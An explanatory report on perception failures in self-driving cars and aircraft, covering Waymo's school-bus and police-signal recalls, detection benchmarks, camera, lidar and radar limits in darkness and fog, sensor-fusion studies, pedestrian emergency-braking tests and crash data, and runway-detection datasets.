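In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its cars were stopping or had already stopped for the bus, but then drove on because their software determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule about clearing the path was old, but it caused trouble only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

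The cars detected the school buses but failed to respond as required. All 3,067 vehicles with the software had the fault, and Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. By 17 November, Waymo had updated every car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

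The violations continued, and at least one seems to have had another cause, a mistake by a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so doing better than human drivers may not be a demanding standard.

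On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. For example, twelve incidents in the first period and thirteen in the second would put most incidents after the fix, but at a much lower monthly rate. The public can't check whether the rate fell, because NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had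 received no citations since March.

It won't be clear how many of the later incidents were perception failures until NHTSA publishes their causes. The recalled defect was not a perception failure, so a better camera or a more accurate bus detector would not have fixed it.

### Police hand signals

Two weeks after the query opened, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could stop for a signal from police or other emergency workers directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and then fail to stay stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating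 the cars by 6 November.

This case is harder to classify. The car detected the officer and at first followed his directions. It could no longer detect him once something blocked its view, but that was not a detection error. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that his last instruction still applied. The published accounts suggest but don't establish that the car treated the instruction as lapsed once the officer disappeared from view. If so, it misinterpreted what the signal required, and the error resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also discarded information it already had.

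Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, argues that such cases are hard because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. His example is the rolling roadblock, in which a California police car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. The first time he encountered one, he was baffled but slowed down and stayed behind, whereas a Waymo car tried to pass one. Hogan didn't need to recognise the manoeuvre to respond safely, and a car could likewise slow down by default when it can't identify what the police are doing. But a car that stops whenever it can't interpret a situation can also get in the way. NHTSA has already documented driverless cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters or drove into emergency scenes.

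### Benchmarks and open-vocabulary models

Benchmarks of unusual road objects mostly test whether software finds an object, and provide little evidence about whether it would respond correctly. CODA, released in 2022, contains 1,500 road scenes with objects such as dogs and pushchairs. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall of at most 12.8% on it. This is a very poor result, but it doesn't mean they missed 87% of the objects, because the measure also penalises loosely placed bounding boxes.

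Progress since then has been fast, at least on still images. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark, tests how well software marks the pixels of objects that belong to no known class. A method that flagged the pixels where an ordinary network had low confidence scored an average precision of 28% on its set of 100 unusual scenes. By 2023, the best methods scored above 90%, partly because their developers had trained them on road scenes with unrelated objects pasted in.

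Open-vocabulary detectors don't need a fixed list of classes. They convert a phrase and each region of an image into lists of numbers, and are trained to make the two lists similar when the phrase describes the region. A developer can look for mattresses by typing "mattress" instead of collecting and labelling pictures of them. DINO-X, released in late 2024, had an average precision of 59.8% on a standard test set of everyday photographs, and 63.3% on the classes labelled rare in that set. It was trained on about 100 million images paired with text, so those classes were probably not rare in its training data. Meta's SAM 3, from November 2025, was trained on about four million distinct phrases and marks every object in a picture or video that matches a given phrase.

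These models have considerably narrowed the gap in naming objects in photographs. In a car, someone still has to choose the phrases the detector searches for, and it may not report a mattress if "mattress" isn't among them. Speed also matters, since a car at 48 km/h travels nearly 7 metres during an extra half-second of computing.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary sentences, could in principle also help a car work out what an object requires it to do. Text about school buses in a model's training data probably includes the rule that drivers must wait for them. But *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* reports that some models had the right information and still answered wrongly. High scores for finding and naming objects would not have prevented the recalled school-bus defect, and probably not the hand-signal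 collision either.

### Rare in the data, ordinary on the street

An object is rare only relative to a particular dataset. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people in a training set is pushing a street vendor's cart, and the detector misses half of them. Those misses add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall miss rate, too little for a developer to notice. On a market street where one person in ten pushes a cart, the same weakness makes the detector miss 5% of the people there. The same arithmetic applies to wheelchair users outside a rehabilitation clinic.

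Volvo said in 2017 that its animal detection system had trouble with kangaroos. It had developed the system in Sweden, where the large animal on the road is the moose. The software estimated an animal's distance from the point where the animal met the ground, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed farther away than it was. Kangaroos are an everyday hazard in parts of rural Australia.

Herzberg's crossing was not unusual for its location. According to Streetsblog USA, pedestrians had crossed that stretch of road before, and the nearest crosswalk was 110 metres away. Uber's software made no allowance for such crossings, even though the road was on its test route in Tempe.

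School buses are a small share of traffic, and a dataset from a country without stop-arm laws would contain none of their signals. But a child who takes the bus gets on or off near traffic twice every school day, at the same stop and often with the same cars going by. In an email to Waymo, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented incidents in Austin alone. Two days after the January case there, a Waymo car passed another bus on a route for children with special needs.

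## Darkness, glare, fog, rain and snow

Bad light and weather can hide even ordinary pedestrians, who appear thousands of times in the training data, because less of the light or radio energy they reflect reaches the sensors. These conditions also persist from one frame to the next. Better training can help a detector use a weak or unfamiliar signal, but not one that never arrived. When a detector misses someone, it isn't always obvious whether the signal was missing or the detector failed to use it.

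### Cameras in the dark and against the sun

A camera measures light by collecting photons in each pixel during a short exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should collect N of them will typically be off by about √N. This noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. At 100 photons, a single pixel can't reliably distinguish a person's coat from the road behind it if the coat is only 5% brighter. A detector can still find the coat by pooling many pixels, unless the person is so far away that the coat covers only a few. A longer exposure collects more photons, but a car at 48 km/h moves 40 centimetres in three hundredths of a second, which blurs nearby objects.

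On an unlit road, nearly all the light comes from the headlights, and it weakens roughly with the square of the distance. A pedestrian at 40 metres gets about a quarter of the light she would get at 20. Low beams also point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so as the car approaches they light her shins well before her face.

Glare is a problem of dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest things a camera can record in one picture. With a low sun in view, a short exposure makes the shade too dark to show a pedestrian, and a long one drives every pixel near the sun to its maximum value. Later processing can't recover the detail lost in those pixels. Many car cameras combine several exposures to widen the range, but a dirty windscreen still scatters sunlight across the rest of the picture.

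### Lidar, radar and dirty covers

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at midnight as at noon, and arguably better, because in daylight the receiver has to separate its echoes from background sunlight. But droplets and snowflakes in the air reflect part of each pulse back early, an effect called backscatter, and the lidar may record these reflections as solid points. The rest of the pulse continues with less energy, so some echoes are too weak to register. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists the results as attenuation, clutter and sparser points. A wet road causes further loss because it acts partly as a mirror, reflecting pulses onwards instead of back to the sensor.

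Car radar mostly uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so fog barely affects the signal. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and scatter some of the signal. Radar's main weakness is coarse resolution in any weather. If a radar can only separate directions at least one degree apart, two objects 50 metres away must be almost 90 centimetres apart to appear as two. A pedestrian beside a parked van may therefore merge with the van's much stronger echo. Radar also picks up unwanted echoes from things like guard rails and manhole covers, so some systems discard stationary echoes, at the risk of missing a person who is standing still.

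All these sensors sit behind a lens or cover that collects water, salt, mud and snow. A droplet on the lens blocks far more of the view than the same droplet ten metres away, and it stays there until something removes it. Small drones have the same problem in rain. Even radar is affected, because a film of water on its cover absorbs radio waves that pass through rain fairly well.

### How much signal survives fog

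Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility V, which is roughly the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast against the background. Contrast falls exponentially with distance d:

contrast remaining = exp(−βd)

Here β measures how quickly the fog removes light per metre. Setting the remaining contrast to 0.05 at distance V gives β = −ln(0.05)/V, or about 3/V. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back, so the exponent doubles:

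lidar signal remaining = exp(−2βd)

When visibility is 100 metres, the extinction coefficient β is 0.03 per metre. An object 50 metres away then keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast, and its lidar return is exp(−3), or 5%, of what it would be in clear air.

| Distance in fog | Contrast left | Lidar signal left | Distance in clear air with the same lidar signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% | 13 m |
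| 25 m | 47% | 22% | 53 m |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | 224 m |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% | about 2,000 m |

The last column also accounts for the lidar echo weakening with the square of the distance, which happens even in clear air. A lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 200 metres on a clear day would lose it beyond about 48 metres in this fog. By Vassilev and colleagues' formula, a car at 48 km/h needs 51 metres to stop on a wet road, so it would be going too fast to stop within the distance at which the lidar detects the coat.

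The calculation ignores false echoes and treats the lidar's near-infrared light like visible light (a reasonable approximation, because fog droplets are much larger than either wavelength). It also assumes that the camera is used in daylight. At night, the headlights' light crosses the fog twice, like the lidar's, so the light from a pedestrian at 50 metres drops to 5%, and the fog in front of the car reflects glare into the lens.

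Rain blocks much less light than fog does. For a given amount of water in the air, the light blocked is inversely proportional to drop size, so fog droplets a hundredth of a millimetre across block about a hundred times as much light as raindrops a millimetre across. Moderate rain probably impairs a camera's view more by wetting the lens and the road surface than by its effect in the air.

### When one sensor degrades

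Sensor fusion should help in these conditions, since darkness hardly affects lidar and fog hardly affects radar. But whether it helps depends on how the software handles a sensor that no longer provides useful data.

*Experimental Evaluation of Road-Crossing Decisions by Autonomous Wheelchairs against Environmental Factors* (Corradini, Grigioni and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment with small wheeled robots. Software estimated the distance to an approaching vehicle by averaging readings from two cameras, each feeding two detectors. If a detector found nothing, the software entered the maximum distance of 4 metres. If one detector put the vehicle at 1 metre and the other three found nothing, the average would be 3.25 metres, and the road would look safer than it was. Leaving out the empty readings would give 1 metre. This second rule led to more accurate decisions about when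 to cross, but did not clearly improve estimates of the danger at each moment.

Fusion networks can develop a similar fault, even though they don't use a fixed average. BEVFusion, a widely used design, merges camera and lidar features in a shared overhead map. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a version trained on clean nuScenes data while removing a growing share of the lidar points. The scores below are average precision out of 100, averaged over all object classes.

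| Lidar points removed | Lidar alone | Lidar with clean camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The camera adds about 4 points to the score when the lidar is intact and 16 when 90% of the lidar points are missing, so the network does compensate for lost lidar data. In one scene with 90% of the lidar points missing, the version with a clean camera detected an object from the start, while the lidar-only version detected it five samples later, when it was closer. At two samples per second, that delay is 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 48 km/h travels 33 metres.

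Kumar and colleagues also blurred the camera images with patterns of real lens dirt. This cut the camera-only score from 35.6 to 20.9, but the fused score only from 68.5 to 65.7. They conclude that the model relies more on lidar than on cameras. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports that every model it tested lost more from corrupted lidar than from corrupted images. The comparison isn't quite fair, since losing 90% of the lidar points is more severe than having a partly dirty lens. Removing points at random is also a crude imitation of fog, which weakens distant returns most and adds false points near the car. The test therefore probably understates how much fog impairs the detection of distant objects.

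Data from real bad weather are less reassuring. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used K-Radar, which contains 58 driving sequences recorded in conditions from clear skies to heavy snow. They sorted the sequences by how much of the camera image was covered by snow, rain or fog. They compared two lidar-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, with versions that also used the camera, and scored them by average precision for bounding boxes seen from above.

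| Detector | Camera image | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added, with reliability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| L4DR | Partly covered | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| L4DR | Fully covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | Clear | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF | Partly covered | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF | Fully covered | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

A camera with a fully covered lens provides no information about the road, but the networks still use its output. 3D-LRF loses a third of its score, so a car with that detector would do better to switch off the covered camera.

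The last column shows a repair. For each part of the image, an extra network estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the camera features there by 0.2 + 0.8R. A patch covered in snow therefore keeps only about a fifth of its influence. Park and colleagues trained this network with labels that marked whole images as clean or covered. When they left out the labels, L4DR did worse than with no reliability map at all (76.4 overall, against 78.6), which suggests that training a network to lower its errors doesn't necessarily teach it to ignore a bad sensor.

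These results cover only saloon cars, so they give no direct evidence about pedestrians. The scores also can't be used to rank weather conditions by difficulty. The original L4DR scored 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal conditions, presumably because the foggy recordings had easier traffic.

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing ten detectors on the same scenes with and without simulated weather. In simulated snow, the two camera-only detectors fell to scores of 2.0 and 5.1, while CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, fell from 59.3 to 55.9. FUTR3D, which uses both sensors, scored 5 points higher than CenterPoint on clean data but 3 points lower in snow. The designs differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if bad images interfered with FUTR3D's use of good lidar data.

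Zhao and colleagues' own detector has separate branches for camera data, lidar data and both combined, and it assigns each possible object to the branch that looks most reliable for it. In simulated fog, BEVFusion's score dropped from 68.5 to 54.1, while this detector's dropped only from 71.1 to 69.2. Its lead in snow was much smaller, at 1.3 points over the next-best detector. Part of the advantage may come from including degraded sensor data in the branch selector's training. CMT, the runner-up in fog, was also trained with one sensor sometimes missing.

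No common scale exists for the severity of these conditions. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that published benchmarks corrupt their data in different ways and to different degrees, so it treats other groups' results only as context. Simulated darkness can be especially misleading. When Corradini and colleagues applied a darkening filter to their videos, the share of frames in which one camera's detector found the vehicle rose from 26% to 65%, perhaps because the filter suppressed the background. Dimming a well-lit picture also doesn't add the noise of real darkness.

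Choosing the best sensor also requires at least one good one, which a car without radar may not have in fog.

### Four outfits and three light levels

Tests of complete cars avoid the question of whether a simulation is realistic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has run many such tests of pedestrian emergency braking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore black clothes, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Light towers set the light level at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams in all twelve combinations of clothing and lighting, and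 high beams only for black clothes on an unlit road.

The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2%, which was a single trial. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination:

| Car | Crossing light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
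|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Forester's figure was 100% everywhere except for reflective strips at 10 lux, where it was 82%.

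Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips at any light level. The strips follow a pattern used on roadworkers' clothing, which works well for human drivers because they quickly recognise the motion of a walker's joints. More light didn't reliably help the cars. The Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, though that difference may be noise. One trial is 2% of the Forester's total, so each car made roughly 50 runs, or about four for each combination of clothing and light level. The result for the strips is more reliable because it was the same in both cars at all three light levels.

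Counting collisions also gives a touch at 2 km/h the same weight as a full-speed impact. The Honda's 95% speed reduction for white clothes at 10 lux leaves an average speed of about 2 km/h, at which a pedestrian would very likely survive being hit. Its 0% reduction for the reflective jacket means an impact at the full 40 km/h.

### Night braking since 2019

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, ran a similar crossing test in 2019 and repeated it with newer versions of the same four models. The mannequin crossed at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. At night, the car used only its low beams and there was no street lighting. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) lists every run, and the table counts the runs in which the car avoided the mannequin. The high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers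 with reflective material that met the highest US class for such clothing.

| Car | Night, 2019 | Night, 2025 | Night, high-visibility | Day, 2025 | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
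| All cars | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Avoidance at night rose from 0% to 60% in six years. High-visibility clothing improved the night results of the Malibu and the Tesla but worsened the Accord's, although the totals show little difference. The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes, but in all five runs with high-visibility clothes it gave no warning, did not brake and hit the mannequin at about 40 km/h.

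Five runs are too few to establish this for the Accord alone. A car that responds 60% of the time would ignore five mannequins in a row about once in a hundred tries, and a car that responds 40% of the time would do so about once in thirteen. But Kidd and Spivey's CR-V, also a Honda, ignored both reflective outfits in every trial, and similar results from two different organisations make a coincidence much less likely.

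The run data also show that braking a few metres later can turn a stop into a collision. Braking at 1 g, a car at 40 km/h needs a little over 6 metres to stop. By day, the Accord began braking about 11 metres from the mannequin. At night, in the runs where it braked, it began between 6 and 10 metres away, and the run in which it braked latest ended in an impact at 17.5 km/h. The Camry began braking at least 12 metres away in nearly every run, day or night.

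The Tesla did worse by day than by night, so darkness can't be the only thing that matters. With ordinary clothes in daylight, it warned the driver in all five runs but never applied the emergency brake. AAA's drivers took their foot off the accelerator after each warning, as a real driver might, and the electric motor then slowed the car. This was enough in three runs, and in the other two the car hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h. (NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust.)

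AAA's results agree with earlier ratings. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 19 of 23 vehicles earned one of the top two grades by day, but only 11 did at night. At night, the Camry was among the four best and the Malibu was among the four that earned no credit.

Automatic braking for pedestrians at night works less well at higher speeds. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 IIHS trials with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. On average, the cars braked early enough to avoid the mannequin at speeds up to 67 km/h by day or with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h at night with low beams. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers left out trials in which the car never braked automatically.

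### What crash records add

Track tests measure how a system responds to a mannequin, so crash records are needed to show whether fewer people get hit. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared crash rates per insured year for cars of the same model with and without the system. It also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect, using the latter as a stand-in for how much people drove each car. Both methods produced similar results, with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with the system.

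In a subset of nearly 650 crashes with more detailed records, the system cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads, according to Automotive Fleet's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems fail to reduce crashes after dark*. This suggests that the cause is the lack of light rather than something else about night driving, such as drunk or tired road users, who are also present on lit streets.

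An analysis of a few hundred crashes could easily miss a small benefit. The cars in those crashes were also older than the ones AAA tested, and may have resembled the 2019 models that failed every night run. The figure for unlit roads is probably better for newer cars, but 2025 models still had trouble in low light in NHTSA's preliminary tests.

MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) uses far more data, with equipment records for 98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 US states. It estimates a reduction of only 9% in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, compared with 49% for the corresponding system for rear-end crashes. The 9% is well below the other pedestrian estimate of about 26%. MITRE counted a wider group of victims and a different set of crashes, which may explain part of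 the gap. Its figure is also an average across nine carmakers, whose systems may differ as much as those tested on the track did.

According to figures AAA cites, about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night. Not all of those deaths were on unlit roads, but a system that helps mainly where there is light will prevent a smaller share of deaths than of crashes.

### What a mannequin on a dry track leaves out

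AAA's mannequin has the build of an average adult man. It crosses the road upright, at a steady pace and a right angle, with nothing in the way and no oncoming headlights shining into the camera. The tests therefore provide no evidence about a child, a wheelchair user or someone who hesitates halfway across.

The track was also flat and dry. A car needs more distance to stop on a wet road. The wet surface also reflects much of the car's headlight beam forwards, away from its camera, and reflects the lights of oncoming cars towards the camera. Dealers had calibrated the sensors on three of AAA's four cars just before testing, but an ordinary car may have a chipped, salt-covered windscreen. In Vassilev and colleagues' simulations, detectors did worse when something partly blocked the object and the weather was also bad, a combination that neither track test included.

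Carmakers know the standard tests and design for them, which is partly why ratings are published. But the mannequin in the IIHS ratings always wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so a system could score well with that outfit and fail with others. The IIHS had given the CR-V its second-highest grade at night, "advanced", before Kidd and Spivey tested it with the mannequin in different clothes.

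Crash records include all these people and conditions, but they usually don't show whether the car detected the person it hit. Both kinds of evidence indicate that current systems work less well in the dark, but neither explains why.

### Physics or training

The Forester, travelling at 40 km/h on an unlit road with its low beams on, stopped for a mannequin in black clothes. The mannequin therefore reflected enough light for a production car to detect a person in time, so darkness alone can't explain why the Honda and Mazda hit it under the same conditions.

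The other two cars may have needed more than better training, because their cameras may record less. The Forester's two forward cameras may give it an advantage, because its system can measure the distance to an obstacle by comparing their views, even before the software recognises a person. But this can't fully explain the difference. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* reports a test of eight small SUVs in full darkness, with sensors ranging from a single camera to radar alone. Some did much better than others, but no one type of technology performed best.

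The Honda's results suggest that it failed for different reasons with different clothing. For black clothes without street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the car's speed reduction from 0% to 40%, so the low beams had provided too little light. At 20 lux, the car slowed by 39% for plain black clothes but not at all when Kidd and Spivey added reflective strips. A shortage of light can't explain that, because the strips send more light back to the camera than black cloth does. Either the strips were so bright that they overwhelmed the camera, which is a hardware limit, or the software had never learned to recognize a set of moving bright bands as a person. Kidd and Spivey leave both possibilities open.

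Stopping for a pedestrian in the dark is physically harder at higher speeds. At 80 km/h the braking distance is four times as long as at 40 km/h, and at four times the distance a pedestrian gets about a sixteenth of the light from the headlights. The Forester's near-perfect record at 40 km/h therefore doesn't show that it could stop at 80 km/h. High beams, street lighting or a lower speed would help, and a sensor that doesn't depend on headlights might too. Training on more pictures of pedestrians at night would probably help less.

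The fusion results similarly suggest that better software could prevent some losses but perhaps not all. In the same simulated fog, BEVFusion lost 14 points and Zhao and colleagues' detector lost 2, so most of the information was evidently still in the data and BEVFusion used it poorly. In simulated snow, even the better detector lost 6 points, and any software may be unable to recover some of that loss. Real fog with a visibility of 100 metres would also limit both detectors, since a lidar can't detect a person whose echo is too weak to register.

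Carmakers could settle many of these cases with the sensor data from a failed run. If a person or another company's detector can find the mannequin in the raw images, the camera recorded enough detail and the fault is in the software. If the mannequin's outline is lost in noise or saturated pixels, retraining the software on those images won't recover it.

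## Blind spots in aircraft: runways, other traffic and people on the ground

Aircraft software also performs poorly with unfamiliar objects and in poor visibility, but its tasks are different. A landing system has to locate the runway. An uncrewed aircraft has to detect other aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position, and a delivery drone has to judge its own height and whether the ground below is clear. Researchers have tested runway detectors mostly on computer-generated images, and traffic detectors on a small number of real flights. For delivery drones, most of the public evidence comes from accidents.

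### Finding a runway from a camera

Airliners can already land themselves at airports that have radio landing beams. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* points out that an aircraft that could land almost anywhere could not rely on them. Airbus trained a neural network to recognise runways because hand-written rules for doing so tend to fail outside controlled settings.

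*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step design. First, a network draws a box around the runway. The second step finds features inside the box, such as the runway's four corners, and the third uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to those features. The paper's experiments cover only the first step.

At long range, small errors in locating the runway's corners can cause large errors in estimated distance. The study's images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so a runway 45 metres wide spans about 7 pixels from 6 kilometres away. If the software judged distance from that width alone, a one-pixel error would make its estimate roughly 900 metres too short or too long. A higher-resolution camera reduces the error, as does using the rest of the runway's outline. The error also shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. At 280 metres,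 the same runway is over 140 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 2 metres.

### Where the training pictures come from

Airbus's ATTOL project (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) ended in 2020 after about 500 test flights, about 450 of which were only for collecting video. Few developers can afford that many flights. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, including Airbus engineers, report that standard detectors could find runways accurately when trained on flight-simulator images and a few labelled real ones.

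LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset that also consists mainly of synthetic images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) generated most of the first version's images from Google Earth and added hand-labelled footage of real landings. Because the positions of the virtual camera and the runway are known, software can calculate where each runway corner appears in a synthetic image without a human labeller. The first version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic.

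The second version covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, with about 980 runways. For each runway, Bougacha and colleagues chose 30 random camera positions along the approach, from 6 kilometres out to 280 metres, and rendered the views from them in three sets of satellite maps and two flight simulators. This produced about 110,000 usable images. They used half of the airports only for testing.

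A standard YOLO detector found runways with an average precision of 96.7% when its predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half, and 81.2% when it had to overlap by three quarters. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. None of the test airports were in the training data, so the detector wasn't relying on memorised runways. But the study reports no score for airports it was trained on, so it doesn't show how much less accurate the detector is at new ones.

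The detector did much worse just outside the flight paths it had trained on. During training, the researchers labelled a runway only if the aircraft was approaching it within a set range of positions and angles. The detector found 57% of 8,178 runway views slightly outside that range, having in effect learned to treat such runways as background. A second detector, trained with those views labelled, found 95% of them. Its average precision inside the range fell from 96.7% to 87.0%, but largely because the scoring counted its extra detections as false alarms. The second detector seems safer, because a gust or a late turn could put a real aircraft just outside the range.

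The source of the training images also mattered. A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the two simulators, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. But all the test images were synthetic, so the scores are evidence only of performance in simulation. A detector that can fail when the renderer changes may also fail with a real camera behind a windscreen.

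### Night, haze and worn paint

The LARD 2.0 scores apply only to good weather and standard markings. Satellite maps can't reproduce clouds and are poor at night scenes, so Bougacha and colleagues left out both. They also excluded runways without the usual white threshold stripes and discarded images with badly degraded or missing markings. Of the 300 busiest airports, they dropped 40 because the satellite pictures were too poor. These exclusions are sensible for a clean dataset, but they make runways with worn or unusual paint rare objects for any detector trained on that dataset.

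At night, a runway's painted markings and the edge of its tarmac largely disappear, and a camera records rows of lights instead. At dusk it may record some of each. A detector trained only on daylight images has little basis for recognizing the lights as a runway, so high scores by day don't predict its performance after dark.

The effect of haze is easier to estimate, using the same contrast formula as for fog. When visibility is 5 kilometres, a runway keeps about 3% of its contrast from 6 kilometres away, 17% from 3 kilometres and 55% from 1 kilometre. Haze would therefore mainly delay the first detection. An airliner flying at 70 metres per second takes 43 seconds to get from 6 kilometres away to 3, and then has about another 43 seconds before it reaches the runway.

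Another dataset, RLD, includes varied weather, but most of its images come from X-Plane, the only source that performed poorly when used alone. Bougacha and colleagues plan to add clouds, night and seasons to LARD.

In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a study with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft. The study mainly aimed to assess a process for checking how such networks are trained. According to the company's announcement in AVweb (2022), its system found both runways it had trained on and new ones during flight tests under "various challenging conditions". This is encouraging for unfamiliar airports, but it is Daedalean's account of its own product.

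### Seeing an aircraft on a collision course

Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, but gliders, balloons and some light aircraft don't, and birds never do.

Distant aircraft are hard to detect partly because they are small in the image. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) notes that ordinary detectors do badly on objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, and recommends images about 2,000 pixels wide. The table shows a light aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan approaching a camera head-on at 100 metres per second. The camera's image is 2,048 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees.

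| Time to collision | Distance | Wingspan in the image | Growth per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 4,000 m | 4 pixels | 0.1 pixels |
| 20 s | 2,000 m | 9 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 10 s | 1,000 m | 18 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 5 s | 500 m | 35 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 2.5 s | 250 m | 71 pixels | 28 pixels |

The wings span 32 pixels only in the last five or six seconds, and from the front they are much thinner than they are wide.

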